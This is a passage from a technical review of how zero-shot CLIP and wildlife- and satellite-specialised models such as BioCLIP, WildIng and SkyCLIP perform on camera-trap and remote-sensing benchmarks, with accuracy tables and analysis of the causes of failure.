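Terra Incognita is a set of camera-trap photographs from the southwestern United States. It has only 16 classes, most of them familiar animals such as coyotes, raccoons and bobcats. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) used MegaDetector, a program that locates animals in camera-trap photographs, to crop each picture around the animal. They then tested models on 13,052 images from locations in the dataset's training set and 17,114 from other locations.

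| Model | Trained on Terra Incognita? | Accuracy, training locations | Accuracy, new locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | no | 39.1 | 34.7 |
| Long-CLIP, zero-shot | no | 42.4 | 37.6 |
| Linear probe on CLIP ViT-B/16 | yes | 78.1 | 67.2 |

Long-CLIP is a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts. CLIP does far better here than random guessing, which would score about 6%, but it still gets about six in ten photographs wrong. Its macro F1 scores, 0.39 and 0.32, are close to its accuracies, so a long tail of rare species doesn't explain the low scores on this dataset.

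This time, zero-shot CLIP scores 4.5 points lower on the new locations. It has trained on neither set, so the photographs from the new locations must be harder for it. The linear probe loses 10.9 points between the same two sets. Perhaps four of those points come from harder photographs and the rest from the move to new cameras. This is a rough estimate, because photographs that are hard for zero-shot CLIP may not be equally hard for the linear probe.

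Zero-shot CLIP can still be the better choice when the only labelled photographs come from somewhere very different. Santamaria and colleagues trained a small layer on top of CLIP's features, using photographs from the Serengeti in Tanzania. The model was 84.8% accurate on other Serengeti photographs. On Terra Incognita, it scored 27.5% at the benchmark's training locations and 16.2% at its new ones, well below zero-shot CLIP.

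### Class names and image features

A zero-shot classifier can fail because the image encoder doesn't capture what distinguishes one species from another, or because the text encoder maps a species' name to a vector far from those of its photographs. A linear probe helps to distinguish these causes because it keeps the image encoder and replaces only the classification head derived from the text.

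For ViT-B/16 on iWildCam, replacing CLIP's zero-shot head with one trained on labelled photographs raises macro F1 from 8.7 to 44.5 on ID photographs and from 11.0 to 31.1 on OOD photographs. Training the whole image encoder as well adds only about 4 more points on each. Most of the benefit of labelled data therefore comes from a better head on features that CLIP already had. Some of the ID gain probably comes from the backgrounds at particular cameras, and the head also learns how common each species is. But the gain is still 20 points at new cameras, where backgrounds from the training cameras help little.

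Noda and colleagues also tested CoOp, a method that replaces the words around the class name with vectors learned from labelled photographs and leaves both encoders unchanged. With 16 training photographs per species, accuracy rose from 7.6% to 40.8% on ID photographs and from 14.7% to 41.4% on OOD photographs. Because each species had the same number of training photographs, CoOp could learn little about which species are common, so learned frequencies are unlikely to explain the gain. Much of CLIP's low zero-shot accuracy therefore seems to come from its text vectors. However, the learned vectors need not correspond to any words, so an equally good English prompt may not exist.

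The image features also have limits. An OOD score of 31.1 is low, and the features may lack some of the information the head needs. Chi, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, report that an earlier method relying entirely on frozen CLIP features did much worse on iWildCam with ViT-B/16 than with a larger encoder. They added a small network that learns directly from the images and also adapted the text features. Together, these changes raised macro F1 by 5.1 points with ViT-B/16.

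### Rare and scientific names

CLIP can learn what a name refers to only from captions that contain that name or a similar one. Many iWildCam species live in tropical forests and rarely appear in holiday photographs, so their names are probably uncommon in web captions. Scientific names should be rarer still. They are unambiguous, whereas one common name can cover several species, but this helps little if they hardly appeared in the text encoder's training data.

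CLIP's higher accuracy on Terra Incognita fits this explanation, since the names there are familiar. But Terra Incognita also has fewer classes and cropped images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of names. CLIP still gets most of those photographs wrong, so rare names can't be the only problem. A larger biological vocabulary isn't enough to solve it either. BioCLIP, which was trained on images of organisms with their taxonomic names, scored only 21.1% and 14.5% on the two Terra Incognita test sets.

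A direct test would be to run one model twice on the same photographs, once with common names and once with scientific names, and compare its score for each species with the number of pretraining captions that mention that species. Counting the captions requires public pretraining data, so the test could use models trained on LAION but not OpenAI's CLIP.

### The wording of the prompt

Better prompt wording helps somewhat, but not reliably. Santamaria and colleagues compared two kinds of text for zero-shot Long-CLIP. Templates such as "A photo captured by a camera trap of a {label}" gave 46.7% accuracy at the training locations and 37.2% at new ones. Species descriptions written by ChatGPT were less accurate at the training locations (40.3%) but slightly more accurate at the new ones (39.1%). Both kinds of text were about 30 points less accurate than the linear probe.

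Chi and colleagues choose among templates automatically. If two species have nearly identical text vectors $t_i$ and $t_j$, no photograph can be much closer to one than to the other. Their procedure therefore measures how crowded the class vectors are:

$$
\sum_{i \neq j} e^{-2\lVert t_i - t_j\rVert^2}.
$$

The sum is large when many classes lie close together. The procedure starts with the template that gives the smallest sum, then goes through the others in order and keeps each one only if averaging it in reduces the sum further. This needs no photographs, but the vectors can be far apart and still be far from the images of the right animals.

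### Small, hidden and badly lit animals

A camera trap photographs whatever triggers it, and many animals are small in the frame. Images are shrunk to 224 pixels across for ViT-B/16, so an animal that takes up 5% of the width is about 11 pixels wide, smaller than one of the model's 16-pixel patches. For ViT-L/14@336px, which uses 336-pixel images, the same animal would be about 17 pixels wide, slightly wider than one of that model's 14-pixel patches. The higher resolution may account for some of the larger model's advantage on iWildCam, but the two models also differ in size.

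The Terra Incognita crops remove most of this difficulty, but zero-shot accuracy on them is still below 40%. Other difficulties remain. Santamaria and colleagues mention poor light at night, blur from slow shutters, animals half hidden by vegetation or cut off by the edge of the frame, and animals so close to the camera that their proportions look wrong. Many camera traps also use infrared light at night, which produces grey images without the colours described in captions and field guides.

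Despite these conditions, the crops usually contain enough information to name the animal. Santamaria and colleagues trained WildCLIP, a version of CLIP for camera traps, on Terra Incognita with its image encoder unfrozen, and it reached 91.7% accuracy at the training locations and 84.5% at the new ones. Night images and odd angles may still hurt zero-shot CLIP because they look so unlike captioned web photographs. Scoring day and night images separately would show how much night images lower its accuracy.

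### The "empty" class

People rarely caption a photograph to say that it contains no animals, so CLIP has little basis for matching a prompt built from the word "empty" to a photograph without them. A prompt describing the background would fit photographs with animals just as well.

The effect of missing empty photographs depends on the measure. About a third of iWildCam photographs are empty, so a model that misses them all can't exceed roughly 67% accuracy. In macro F1, "empty" is one class among 182 and contributes at most about half a point directly. The indirect effect may be larger, because every empty frame classified as an animal lowers that animal's precision. But the class isn't the main reason for the low scores, since zero-shot accuracy was still below 15% when Noda and colleagues left it out.

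### Larger models and better-filtered data

Going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14@336px raises zero-shot macro F1 on iWildCam by 6.4 points in-distribution and 4.5 points out-of-distribution. These are large relative gains, but the larger model's zero-shot out-of-distribution score is still less than half that of a linear probe on the smaller model.

Another approach is to improve the pretraining data. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark in which researchers compete to choose the best training set while the model, training code and amount of computation stay fixed, whereas most benchmarks fix the data and let researchers change the model. In the main track, they select from a pool of up to 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The competition has four scales, from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion training examples, counting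 repeats. The largest trains a ViT-L/14.

Each trained model then takes 38 zero-shot tests, three of them from WILDS:

| Dataset | Test images | Classes | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 42,791 | 182 | macro F1 |
| FMoW | 22,108 | 62 | worst-region accuracy |
| Camelyon17 | 85,054 | 2 | accuracy |

DataComp uses the out-of-distribution test sets, so it provides no in-distribution scores for comparison. Gadre and colleagues reused Radford and colleagues' prompt templates where they could, and otherwise borrowed templates from similar tasks, to avoid tuning the wording to particular models. They also removed near-copies of the test images from the training pool.

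Filtering the training data improved accuracy. The best training set, DataComp-1B, contains 1.4 billion image-caption pairs that passed two main filters. The image had to resemble ImageNet photographs, and an existing CLIP model had to rate the image and caption as a good match. A ViT-L/14 trained on these pairs reached 79.2% on ImageNet and averaged 66.3% over the 38 tests. The same model trained on the unfiltered pool scored 72.3% and 62.1%, and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 75.5% and 61.7%.

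These averages are a poor measure of performance on camera traps because iWildCam is only one of 38 equally weighted tests. Doubling an iWildCam score of 15.5 would raise the average by only 0.4 points. ImageNet accuracy is also an unreliable guide. Across the models in DataComp, its correlation with the 38-test average is 0.99, but its correlation with individual tests varies widely and is sometimes negative. The two filters used to build DataComp-1B might even hurt performance on camera traps, since a grainy night photograph captioned with the name of an obscure rodent could easily fail both.

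Later work on filtering uses the same tests. *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) trained networks to do the filtering and found that a network's own accuracy on image tasks doesn't predict how well it filters. A larger model, ViT-H/14, trained on five billion pairs selected this way, reaches 84.4% on ImageNet and averages 70.8% over the 38 tests. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) reached 40.1% on ImageNet at DataComp's second-smallest scale, compared with 30.5% for a strong filter from the original paper. Papers on filtering usually report ImageNet, its shifted versions, a varied collection of vision tasks called VTAB, image-text retrieval, and the overall average. iWildCam is in none of the first four groups, so its score counts only toward the overall average, where even a large change would barely show.

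## BioCLIP and other image-text models trained for wildlife

CLIP scores low on camera-trap photographs partly because web captions rarely contain the species' names. One remedy is to continue training CLIP on images of organisms labelled with the names biologists use. *BioCLIP*, by Stevens, Wu and colleagues, did this for animals, plants and fungi in general. Other models start from CLIP and specialise in camera traps.

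### How BioCLIP is built

BioCLIP's training set, TreeOfLife-10M, contains 10.4 million images of 454,103 taxa (a taxon is a named group of organisms, such as a species or a family). About 6.6 million images come from the Encyclopedia of Life, an online catalogue that covers almost all of these taxa. Another 2.7 million are photographs of 10,000 species from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers upload their sightings. The rest are laboratory images of insects, and most of these images are labelled by family but not by species.

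Stevens and colleagues started from OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 and trained it for 100 more passes through this data, with the same contrastive loss but a new kind of caption. Biologists classify a species by seven ranks: kingdom, phylum, class, order, family, genus and species. A *taxonomic name* lists all seven in order, and a *scientific name* lists only the last two. The black-billed magpie's scientific name is *Pica hudsonia*, and its taxonomic name is *Animalia Chordata Aves Passeriformes Corvidae Pica hudsonia*. A caption can be the common name, the scientific name, the taxonomic name, or either of the last two combined with the common name.

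At each training step, every image gets one of its captions at random, so that the model can work with whichever kind of name a user has.

The long captions are meant to help with species missing from the training set. CLIP's text encoder represents each word using only that word and the ones before it. The taxonomic names of two ferns, *Onoclea sensibilis* and *Onoclea hintonii*, differ only in the last word, so the encoder represents them identically up to that point. If only the first fern is in the training set, its photographs still teach the model roughly where ferns of that genus belong. The second fern's caption should then get a vector in the right area, even though its last word is new. An ordinary classifier has outputs only for the species it trained on.

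The shared taxonomic ranks don't show how a new species differs from its closest relatives, so they should help most when the candidates come from different families.

To test the idea, Stevens and colleagues removed 400 threatened or near-threatened species from the training data and used 30 images of each as a test set, called Rare Species. They trained models on a tenth of TreeOfLife-10M with different captions. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on the unseen species for each kind of name used at test time.

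| Training captions | Common | Scientific | Taxonomic | Taxonomic + common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common only | 24.9 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 21.0 |
| Scientific only | 11.0 | 22.3 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Taxonomic only | 11.8 | 10.1 | 26.6 | 24.8 |
| Taxonomic + common | 20.5 | 8.0 | 19.7 | 30.4 |
| Random mixture | 26.1 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 30.9 |

Spelling out the higher taxonomic ranks raised accuracy modestly, from 22.3% to 26.6%. Common names alone did almost as well, perhaps because many contain a group name, such as "magpie" or "warbler", that CLIP had already learned. Training on a mixture of name types matters more in practice, because a model trained on one type often loses more than half its accuracy when the user supplies another. The mixture avoids this with no drawback.

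### Zero-shot and few-shot tests against CLIP

Stevens and colleagues compared BioCLIP with CLIP on ten sets of images, including birds, insects, plankton, fungi and diseased leaves. For the few-shot tests, they averaged the image vectors of one or five labelled examples per class and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. These tests measure only the image features because they don't use class names.

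| Model (all ViT-B/16) | Zero-shot, mean | One-shot, mean | Five-shot, mean | Zero-shot, Rare Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21.9 | 33.6 | 51.5 | 31.8 |
| BioCLIP recipe, iNaturalist photographs only | 31.7 | 47.5 | 65.1 | 21.3 |
| BioCLIP | 39.4 | 50.3 | 68.8 | 38.0 |

BioCLIP leads by about 17 points in all three settings. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 58.5% to 91.4% on a set of plant photographs and from 49.9% to 72.1% on birds, but only from 26.1% to 28.4% on a set of plant diseases.

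The results on Rare Species are weaker. The model trained only on iNaturalist's 10,000 species scored 10.5 points below the CLIP model it started from, so specialised training can reduce a model's accuracy outside its specialty. BioCLIP beat CLIP by 6.2 points, but Stevens and colleagues generally gave CLIP common names, which suit it best, and gave BioCLIP both taxonomic and common names. With common names alone, BioCLIP scored 31.6%, no better than CLIP.

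### From clear photographs to camera traps

None of the ten tests uses camera traps. On Terra Incognita, BioCLIP scores 21.1% and 14.5%, which is 18 to 20 points below the CLIP model it started from. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo report the same figures in *CATALOG* (2024) and in their later WildIng paper, so the two papers count as one measurement.

The label names may explain part of BioCLIP's deficit on Terra Incognita. They are common names, and BioCLIP performs best when the taxonomy is included. But on Rare Species, adding the taxonomy to the common name raised its score by only 6.4 points, about a third of the deficit on Terra Incognita.

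BioCLIP's image features are still useful on camera-trap images. When Santamaria and colleagues trained a small added layer on Terra Incognita's own labels, the BioCLIP version came within 2.4 points of the CLIP version at the training locations and within 5.7 at new locations. BioCLIP's poor results therefore seem to come mostly from how it matches camera-trap images to names. It learned this matching from catalogue pictures, volunteers' photographs and laboratory images, and it doesn't carry over well to images such as a grey, blurred crop of a coyote.

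### BioCLIP 2 and BioCLIP 2.5

*BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) used the same training method as BioCLIP at a larger scale. Its training set, TreeOfLife-200M, has 214 million images of 952,257 taxa. Most come from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which pools records from many providers and supplied 151 million citizen-science images, 51.8 million images of museum specimens and 617,800 camera-trap images.

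Camera-trap images make up about 0.3% of the training set. Gu and colleagues used MegaDetector to discard frames without a visible animal, so the training set has few examples of the "empty" class, which accounts for a third of iWildCam. They also removed copies and near-copies of the test images.

BioCLIP 2 uses the larger ViT-L/14 and starts from a CLIP model trained on LAION. To limit forgetting, Gu and colleagues mixed in 26 million ordinary image-caption pairs from LAION throughout training. These pairs have their own final projection layer because ordinary captions and taxonomic names pull the image vectors in different directions. In a smaller trial, sharing one layer lowered Rare Species accuracy from 46.1% to 44.8%, while separate layers raised it to 47.2%.

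The camera-trap test combines five datasets from different settings, including Namibian desert, Colombian savanna and islands with endangered species. Imageomics, the institute behind the BioCLIP models, reports that the test has 2,586 images. Each dataset covers 16 to 39 species, with the same number of images for each species within a dataset. Four datasets use scientific names and one, Island Conservation, uses common names. The first column below averages the four that use scientific names.

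| Model | Zero-shot, scientific names | Zero-shot, common names | One-shot, all five | Five-shot, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION) | 30.2 | 27.1 | 36.0 | 53.9 |
| BioTrove-CLIP | 10.1 | 13.2 | 31.2 | 47.9 |
| BioCLIP | 35.0 | 18.4 | 35.0 | 54.3 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 56.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 | 67.7 |
| DINOv2 | – | – | 47.7 | 66.8 |

BioCLIP 2 averages 53.9% over all five datasets, compared with 31.7% for BioCLIP and 29.5% for CLIP. The original BioCLIP beats CLIP only where the test uses scientific names, which put CLIP at a disadvantage. On the dataset with common names, BioCLIP trails CLIP by 8.7 points, much as it does on Terra Incognita, although CLIP is the larger model here.

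BioTrove-CLIP is the clearest evidence that training on good photographs is not enough to make a model accurate on camera-trap images. It was trained on images from BioTrove, a collection of 162 million iNaturalist images. It recognises 64.4% of the images in a plant test but only about a tenth of camera-trap images, far fewer than general CLIP recognises.

Gu and colleagues plausibly credit BioCLIP 2's improvement to its wider range of species and image types, but the encoder, starting weights and amount of data also changed. A ViT-L/14 trained on the older TreeOfLife-10M reached 46.1% on Rare Species, nine points above BioCLIP, so a bigger starting model helps by itself. Training BioCLIP 2 without the camera-trap images would show how much those images contribute.

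The few-shot columns suggest that the gain comes mostly from having learned species names. DINOv2 was trained on images without captions or species labels, yet with five labelled photographs per species its accuracy is within a point of BioCLIP 2's. Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, also found that DINOv2 performs well on camera-trap images. Their system, which compares each photograph with similar stored ones, was 1.0% behind trained classifiers on a dataset from the southwestern United States and 4.7% behind on one from Central Europe. BioCLIP 2 is more useful when there are no labelled photographs. Its zero-shot accuracy of 53.9% is higher than its one-shot accuracy, so having a species' name improves its accuracy more than having a single labelled photograph.

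According to Imageomics' *Model Card for BioCLIP 2.5 Huge*, this 2026 successor to BioCLIP 2 uses a ViT-H/14 and 19 million more images, and it scores 58.7% on the same camera-trap test. It scores 85.5% on Rare Species, up from 76.8% for BioCLIP 2 and 37.1% for BioCLIP. The Rare Species scores for BioCLIP 2 and 2.5 probably don't measure performance on unseen species, because TreeOfLife-200M covers 77% of the world's threatened species, and Gu and colleagues describe removing the test images from the training data but not other images of the same species.

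### One camera at a time

Ecologists often care more about a model's accuracy at a particular camera than about its average over many. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored BioCLIP 2 separately on each of 546 cameras from 17 datasets. Zero-shot accuracy, averaged over species and then over successive periods of about a month, was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

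These scores are much higher than 53.9% because the task is easier. Jeon and colleagues cropped the images around the animals, gave the model a list of the species expected at each camera, and left species with fewer than ten images in a period out of the main results. On iWildCam, the model must choose among all 182 classes for every photograph. Ecologists can usually supply a list of expected species, so Jeon and colleagues' scores give a fair picture of use at an established site.

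Fine-tuning on labelled images from the same camera can make a model less accurate than it was zero-shot. At 20 of the cameras, Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned BioCLIP 2 on all the labelled images so far and tested it on the next period. Its accuracy averaged 53.2%, compared with 75.8% for the zero-shot model. Even at a fixed camera, the animals and vegetation change from one period to the next, and each period has few images of most species. Training fewer parameters, with a loss that gives rare species more weight, raised the average to 82.2%.

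### Three models made for camera traps

WildCLIP, CATALOG and WildIng all start from a CLIP model and train directly on camera-trap photographs. Santamaria and colleagues trained all three on Snapshot Serengeti, a Tanzanian dataset with 230,971 training images in 46 classes, and tested them on Terra Incognita. Terra Incognita comes from another continent, so the test combines a new region with new species. MegaDetector crops the images in both datasets.

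**WildCLIP** turns the labels of Serengeti camera-trap photographs into captions and fine-tunes CLIP's whole image encoder (about 86 million parameters) on the image-caption pairs. A second version, WildCLIP-LwF ("learning without forgetting"), adds a loss term that penalises departures from the original CLIP's outputs. The aim is to adapt the model to these photographs without losing its ability to recognise animals that don't live in the Serengeti.

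**CATALOG** leaves CLIP's encoders frozen and adds a second description of each photograph, in words. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, writes a paragraph about the animal's appearance. Its prompt resembles one from Fabian, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images*, whose system identifies species by matching such descriptions to a knowledge base. BERT, an older language model that accepts longer texts than CLIP does, turns the paragraph into a vector, and a small trainable network converts that vector to the length CLIP uses. Call the result $l(x)$ and CLIP's own image vector $v(x)$. The score of class $c$ is

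$$
s_c(x) = \alpha \cos\big(v(x), t_c\big) + (1-\alpha)\cos\big(l(x), t_c\big),
$$

where $t_c$ is the average text vector of several ChatGPT descriptions of the species and a set of camera-trap templates. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.6, so the picture counts slightly more than the paragraph. Training adjusts only the small network, so as to raise the score of the correct class relative to the others. The hope is that "a stout body and short legs" describes a badger equally well in any landscape.

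**WildIng**, by the same researchers, keeps this design but replaces both CLIP and BERT with Long-CLIP, so the encoders that produce the picture and paragraph vectors were trained together. It drops the templates and sets $\alpha$ to 0.5. It has 813,339 trainable parameters and trains on the Serengeti images in about half an hour on one older graphics processor, while WildCLIP takes 13.4 hours on a newer one.

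Paired figures in the table are accuracies at Terra Incognita's training locations and at its new locations. Both are new to a model trained on Serengeti images, so the distinction means little for such a model. The WildCLIP figures come from the WildIng paper.

| Model | Serengeti to Serengeti | Serengeti to Terra Incognita | Terra Incognita to Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | – | 39.1 / 34.7 | – |
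| WildCLIP | 68.7 | 41.6 / 37.5 | 91.7 / 84.5 |
| WildCLIP-LwF | 69.5 | 43.7 / 40.2 | 88.9 / 82.9 |
| CATALOG | 90.6 | 48.6 / 41.9 | 89.6 / 84.3 |
| WildIng | 90.7 | 50.1 / 40.0 | 84.1 / 75.8 |

All four trained models beat zero-shot CLIP in the new region, and all do far better in the region they trained on. The size of the drop between regions is hard to interpret for CATALOG and WildIng because Santamaria and colleagues unfroze the image encoder and changed the training settings for the tests within one region. WildIng's scores of 90.7% within one region and 50.1% in the new region therefore come from two different versions of the model.

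WildCLIP scores less than three points higher on Terra Incognita than the CLIP model it started from, despite training on more than 200,000 photographs from Africa. It is unclear whether its extra loss term, meant to reduce forgetting, helps. The term added two to three points in the WildIng paper, but in the CATALOG paper it raised the score by 1.2 points at one set of locations and lowered it by 2.7 at the other. When the model was trained on Terra Incognita itself, the term lowered the score by about two points.

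CATALOG's improvement over CLIP comes from better class descriptions and from adding LLaVA paragraphs and a trained network. The descriptions alone gave 44.4% accuracy at the training locations and 34.7% at new locations. They account for over half of the gain at the training locations but none of it at the new ones. The paragraphs can't replace the image, since accuracy without CLIP's image vector was only about 15%.

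WildIng is not clearly better than CATALOG. It is 1.5 points ahead at one set of locations and 2 points behind at the other, and its scores vary by about 2 points between random seeds. The 30% improvement highlighted in its abstract is over BioCLIP, which is a weak baseline here. Long-CLIP, the model inside WildIng, reaches 46.7% and 37.2% with camera-trap templates and no training, so the rest of the system adds about three points.

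Both models also depend heavily on the quality of the text. With class descriptions from Llama, Qwen or Phi instead of ChatGPT, WildIng's accuracy fell to at most 30% at the training locations and 23% at the new ones, well below plain CLIP. LLaVA mistakenly described one animal as a horse, and for very unclear images it wrote paragraphs unrelated to the picture. The added text may therefore help least on the photographs that are hardest for CLIP.

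Local labels still help much more than any of these designs. At both sets of locations, the linear probe on ordinary CLIP, trained on 12,313 photographs from Terra Incognita, scores over 25 points higher than the best model trained on Serengeti data.

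## General and specialized models on satellite images

Zero-shot CLIP identifies the land use in about a quarter of FMoW's satellite images. Wortsman and colleagues measured 28.0% ID accuracy and 23.8% worst-region OOD accuracy for ViT-L/14@336px. Goyal and colleagues measured 20.4% and 18.7% for the smaller ViT-B/16. Random guessing among the 62 classes would be right 1.6% of the time.

For both models, the second figure is only slightly lower than the first, but the first is an average and the second is for the worst region. Chi and colleagues report that their ViT-B/16 averages 16.3% on the OOD images and scores 14.5% in its worst region. That 1.8-point gap is about as large as the drop in Goyal and colleagues' figures, so the later images may be no harder for zero-shot CLIP than the earlier ones. Chi and colleagues' worst-region score is 4 points below Goyal and colleagues' score for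 the same model, probably because the prompts differ.

Training the image encoder matters more on FMoW than on iWildCam, where replacing the text-derived head accounted for most of the benefit of labelled data. On FMoW, a linear probe on ViT-B/16 raises ID accuracy to 48.2% and worst-region OOD accuracy to 30.5%. Training the encoder as well adds another 20 points ID and 9 points OOD, compared with about 4 points on iWildCam. CLIP's image features seem to lack more of what a classifier needs for satellite images than for camera-trap photographs.

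### EuroSAT and RESISC45

CLIP's developers had already found this weakness on two other collections of overhead images, EuroSAT (ten classes of land use and land cover) and RESISC45 (45 kinds of scene). On both, zero-shot CLIP did worse than a linear probe on an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. On EuroSAT, it also did worse than a classifier trained on CLIP's own features with one labelled image per class. The developers noted that people with no special training can classify satellite images reliably.

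*SkyScript* (Wang, Prabha and colleagues, 2023) reports that CLIP ViT-L/14 has zero-shot accuracies of 41.9% on EuroSAT, 66.7% on RESISC45 and 26.2% on FMoW. Fine-tuning on labeled images makes a large difference on EuroSAT, where Goyal and colleagues reached 99% with the smaller ViT-B/16.

Every model in Wang and colleagues' comparison scored lower on FMoW than on any of the other seven scene-classification tests. The number of classes doesn't explain this, since CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 55.1%, about twice its FMoW score, on one of the other seven, a 70-class test that Wang and colleagues built themselves.

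### Rare images and ambiguous labels

One likely cause is that web pages seldom pair satellite images with descriptions. Companies and government agencies own most of these images and usually distribute them without text. Wang and colleagues ran a classifier over LAION-2B, a public set of 2.3 billion captioned web images, and found 726,000 overhead images, or 0.03%. At the same rate, CLIP's training set would include only about 125,000.

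Rarity can't be the whole explanation for FMoW, though. When Wang and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-L/14 further on those 726,000 pairs, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.3% on EuroSAT but only from 26.2% to 27.2% on FMoW.

The labels are probably a larger part of the problem. They name what a site is used for, which may not be visible from above. For example, a hospital and an office block can have similar roofs. Another class is "impoverished settlement", a phrase few people would use to caption a satellite image.

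One image can also show several of the 62 classes, such as a shopping mall and its car park, but only one answer counts as correct. A model trained on FMoW can learn which answer the annotators tended to choose, while a zero-shot model has only the class names. *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Multi-Retrieval* (Hachnochi, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to zero-shot tests on classification datasets in general. The designers of these datasets had trained classifiers in mind, for which overlapping classes matter less.

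### Differences between regions

Buildings with the same purpose look different in different parts of the world, so a model's accuracy depends on where the images come from. *Accuracy on the Line* tested many kinds of model and found that accuracy on the later images was generally lowest for Africa. Africa also has the second-fewest training images, after Oceania.

A shortage of training images doesn't fully explain Africa's low score. The first baseline of Koh and colleagues did much better on the later images from Oceania, even though it had fewer training images from there than from Africa. It also did well on the earlier African images, so changes in the African images between the two periods must account for much of the drop.

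Zero-shot models have had no FMoW training, so a regional gap in their scores must come from their pretraining or from the images themselves. The evidence for such a gap is limited. In Chi and colleagues' results, ViT-L/14 scores 21.1% on average but 13.3% in its worst region, a gap of almost 8 points, while the gap for ViT-B/16 is under 2. ViT-L/14, the larger model, scores higher on average but slightly lower in its worst region. By contrast, the worst-region score of ViT-L/14@336px in Wortsman and colleagues' tests is 5 points above Goyal and colleagues' score for ViT-B/16. The worst region is not named for these zero-shot scores, so it may not be Africa.

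Five regions are also a coarse division. *OT on the Map* (2026) instead treats each country as a domain, because conditions vary so much within a continent. It uses only images from 2016 and 2017, to keep differences between years small, and covers the 25 countries or regions with the most training images. This shows geographic shift in more detail, but it leaves out the countries with the fewest images for a model trained on FMoW to learn from.

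### A zero-shot score for wealth

The task in PovertyMap is to predict a village's wealth, so there are no class names for CLIP to compare with each image. Chi and colleagues instead wrote a single prompt, "A satellite image showing the wealth_index", and used the similarity between its text vector and each image's vector as the prediction. They dropped five of the eight image channels because CLIP accepts only three.

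A similarity isn't in units of wealth, but the benchmark's measure doesn't require it to be. PovertyMap uses Pearson's correlation between the predictions $s_i$ and the true values $y_i$:

$$
r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.
$$

Multiplying all predictions by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change $r$, so CLIP only needs to give wealthier villages higher similarities. The same predictions would look useless if they were judged by the error in each village's predicted wealth.

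The table shows the correlations in countries outside the training set. The last column gives the lower of the urban and rural correlations.

| Model | Trained on PovertyMap? | All areas | Lower of urban and rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | no | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | no | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| First WILDS baseline | yes | 0.78 | 0.45 |

Chi and colleagues call it surprising that this works at all. But part of the overall correlation may come from telling towns from countryside, since towns are usually richer and look very different from above. Within the harder of the two groups, where that clue is missing, ViT-B/16's correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in wealth. The phrase "wealth index" also doesn't indicate whether a place is rich or poor. Trying one prompt about a wealthy village and another about a poor one would show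 whether CLIP's text vector has anything to do with wealth.

With labels, PovertyMap can test a real shift to new countries. Chi and colleagues' adapted CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 0.56 on the worse group, matching the best earlier method in their comparison, which used an ordinary convolutional network. CLIP's much larger pretraining set brought no clear advantage on this dataset.

### RemoteCLIP, GeoRSCLIP and SkyCLIP

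Several groups have trained CLIP further on overhead images, and their main difficulty was finding text to go with the images. RemoteCLIP uses 166,000 images from existing labelled datasets, with captions made from the outlines and boxes around objects, so the captions cover only the kinds of object in those datasets. GeoRSCLIP uses RS5M, a set of 5 million image-text pairs that combines web images with automatically written captions.

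Wang and colleagues built SkyCLIP's training set, SkyScript, from OpenStreetMap, a public map database in which volunteers tag objects with descriptions such as "surface: asphalt". They selected objects at random from 400,000 small squares around the world, added more objects with rare tags, and fetched an image of each object's location from Google Earth Engine.

Many tags describe things satellites can't see, such as a house number. Others, such as a power pole, are visible only at high resolution. Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers, one to predict whether a tag is visible from above and another to predict the coarsest resolution at which it is visible. They joined the remaining tags into captions such as "power pole, surrounded by power minor line". They then used CLIP to rate how well each caption fitted its image and kept the top-rated half of 5.2 million pairs. In a manual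 check of 1,000 image-tag pairs, 96.1% were correct.

The table gives Wang and colleagues' zero-shot accuracies. All the models are ViT-L/14.

| Model | Further training data | FMoW | EuroSAT | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 26.2 | 41.9 | 66.7 |
| RemoteCLIP | 166,000 images | 16.8 | 27.8 | 74.3 |
| SkyCLIP, best-matching 20% of pairs | about 1 million pairs | 28.0 | 53.6 | 70.7 |
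| SkyCLIP, best-matching 50% of pairs | 2.6 million pairs | 27.1 | 51.3 | 70.9 |

RemoteCLIP scores higher than CLIP on RESISC45 but lower by more than 9 points on FMoW and 14 on EuroSAT. Training on a narrow set of captions made it worse at other kinds of overhead images, much as training on 10,000 species made one version of BioCLIP worse at rare species.

SkyCLIP is better than CLIP on average, but it gains at most 2 points on FMoW. Using the best-matching 50% of image-text pairs instead of the best-matching 20% doesn't help on FMoW. The filter may be part of the reason, because it keeps pairs that CLIP already scores as similar and can discard correct pairs from which CLIP would have learned something new.

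Freezing CLIP's image encoder during this training lowered average accuracy more than freezing the text encoder did. That fits the FMoW results for ViT-B/16, where a new head was not enough and the image features also had to change.

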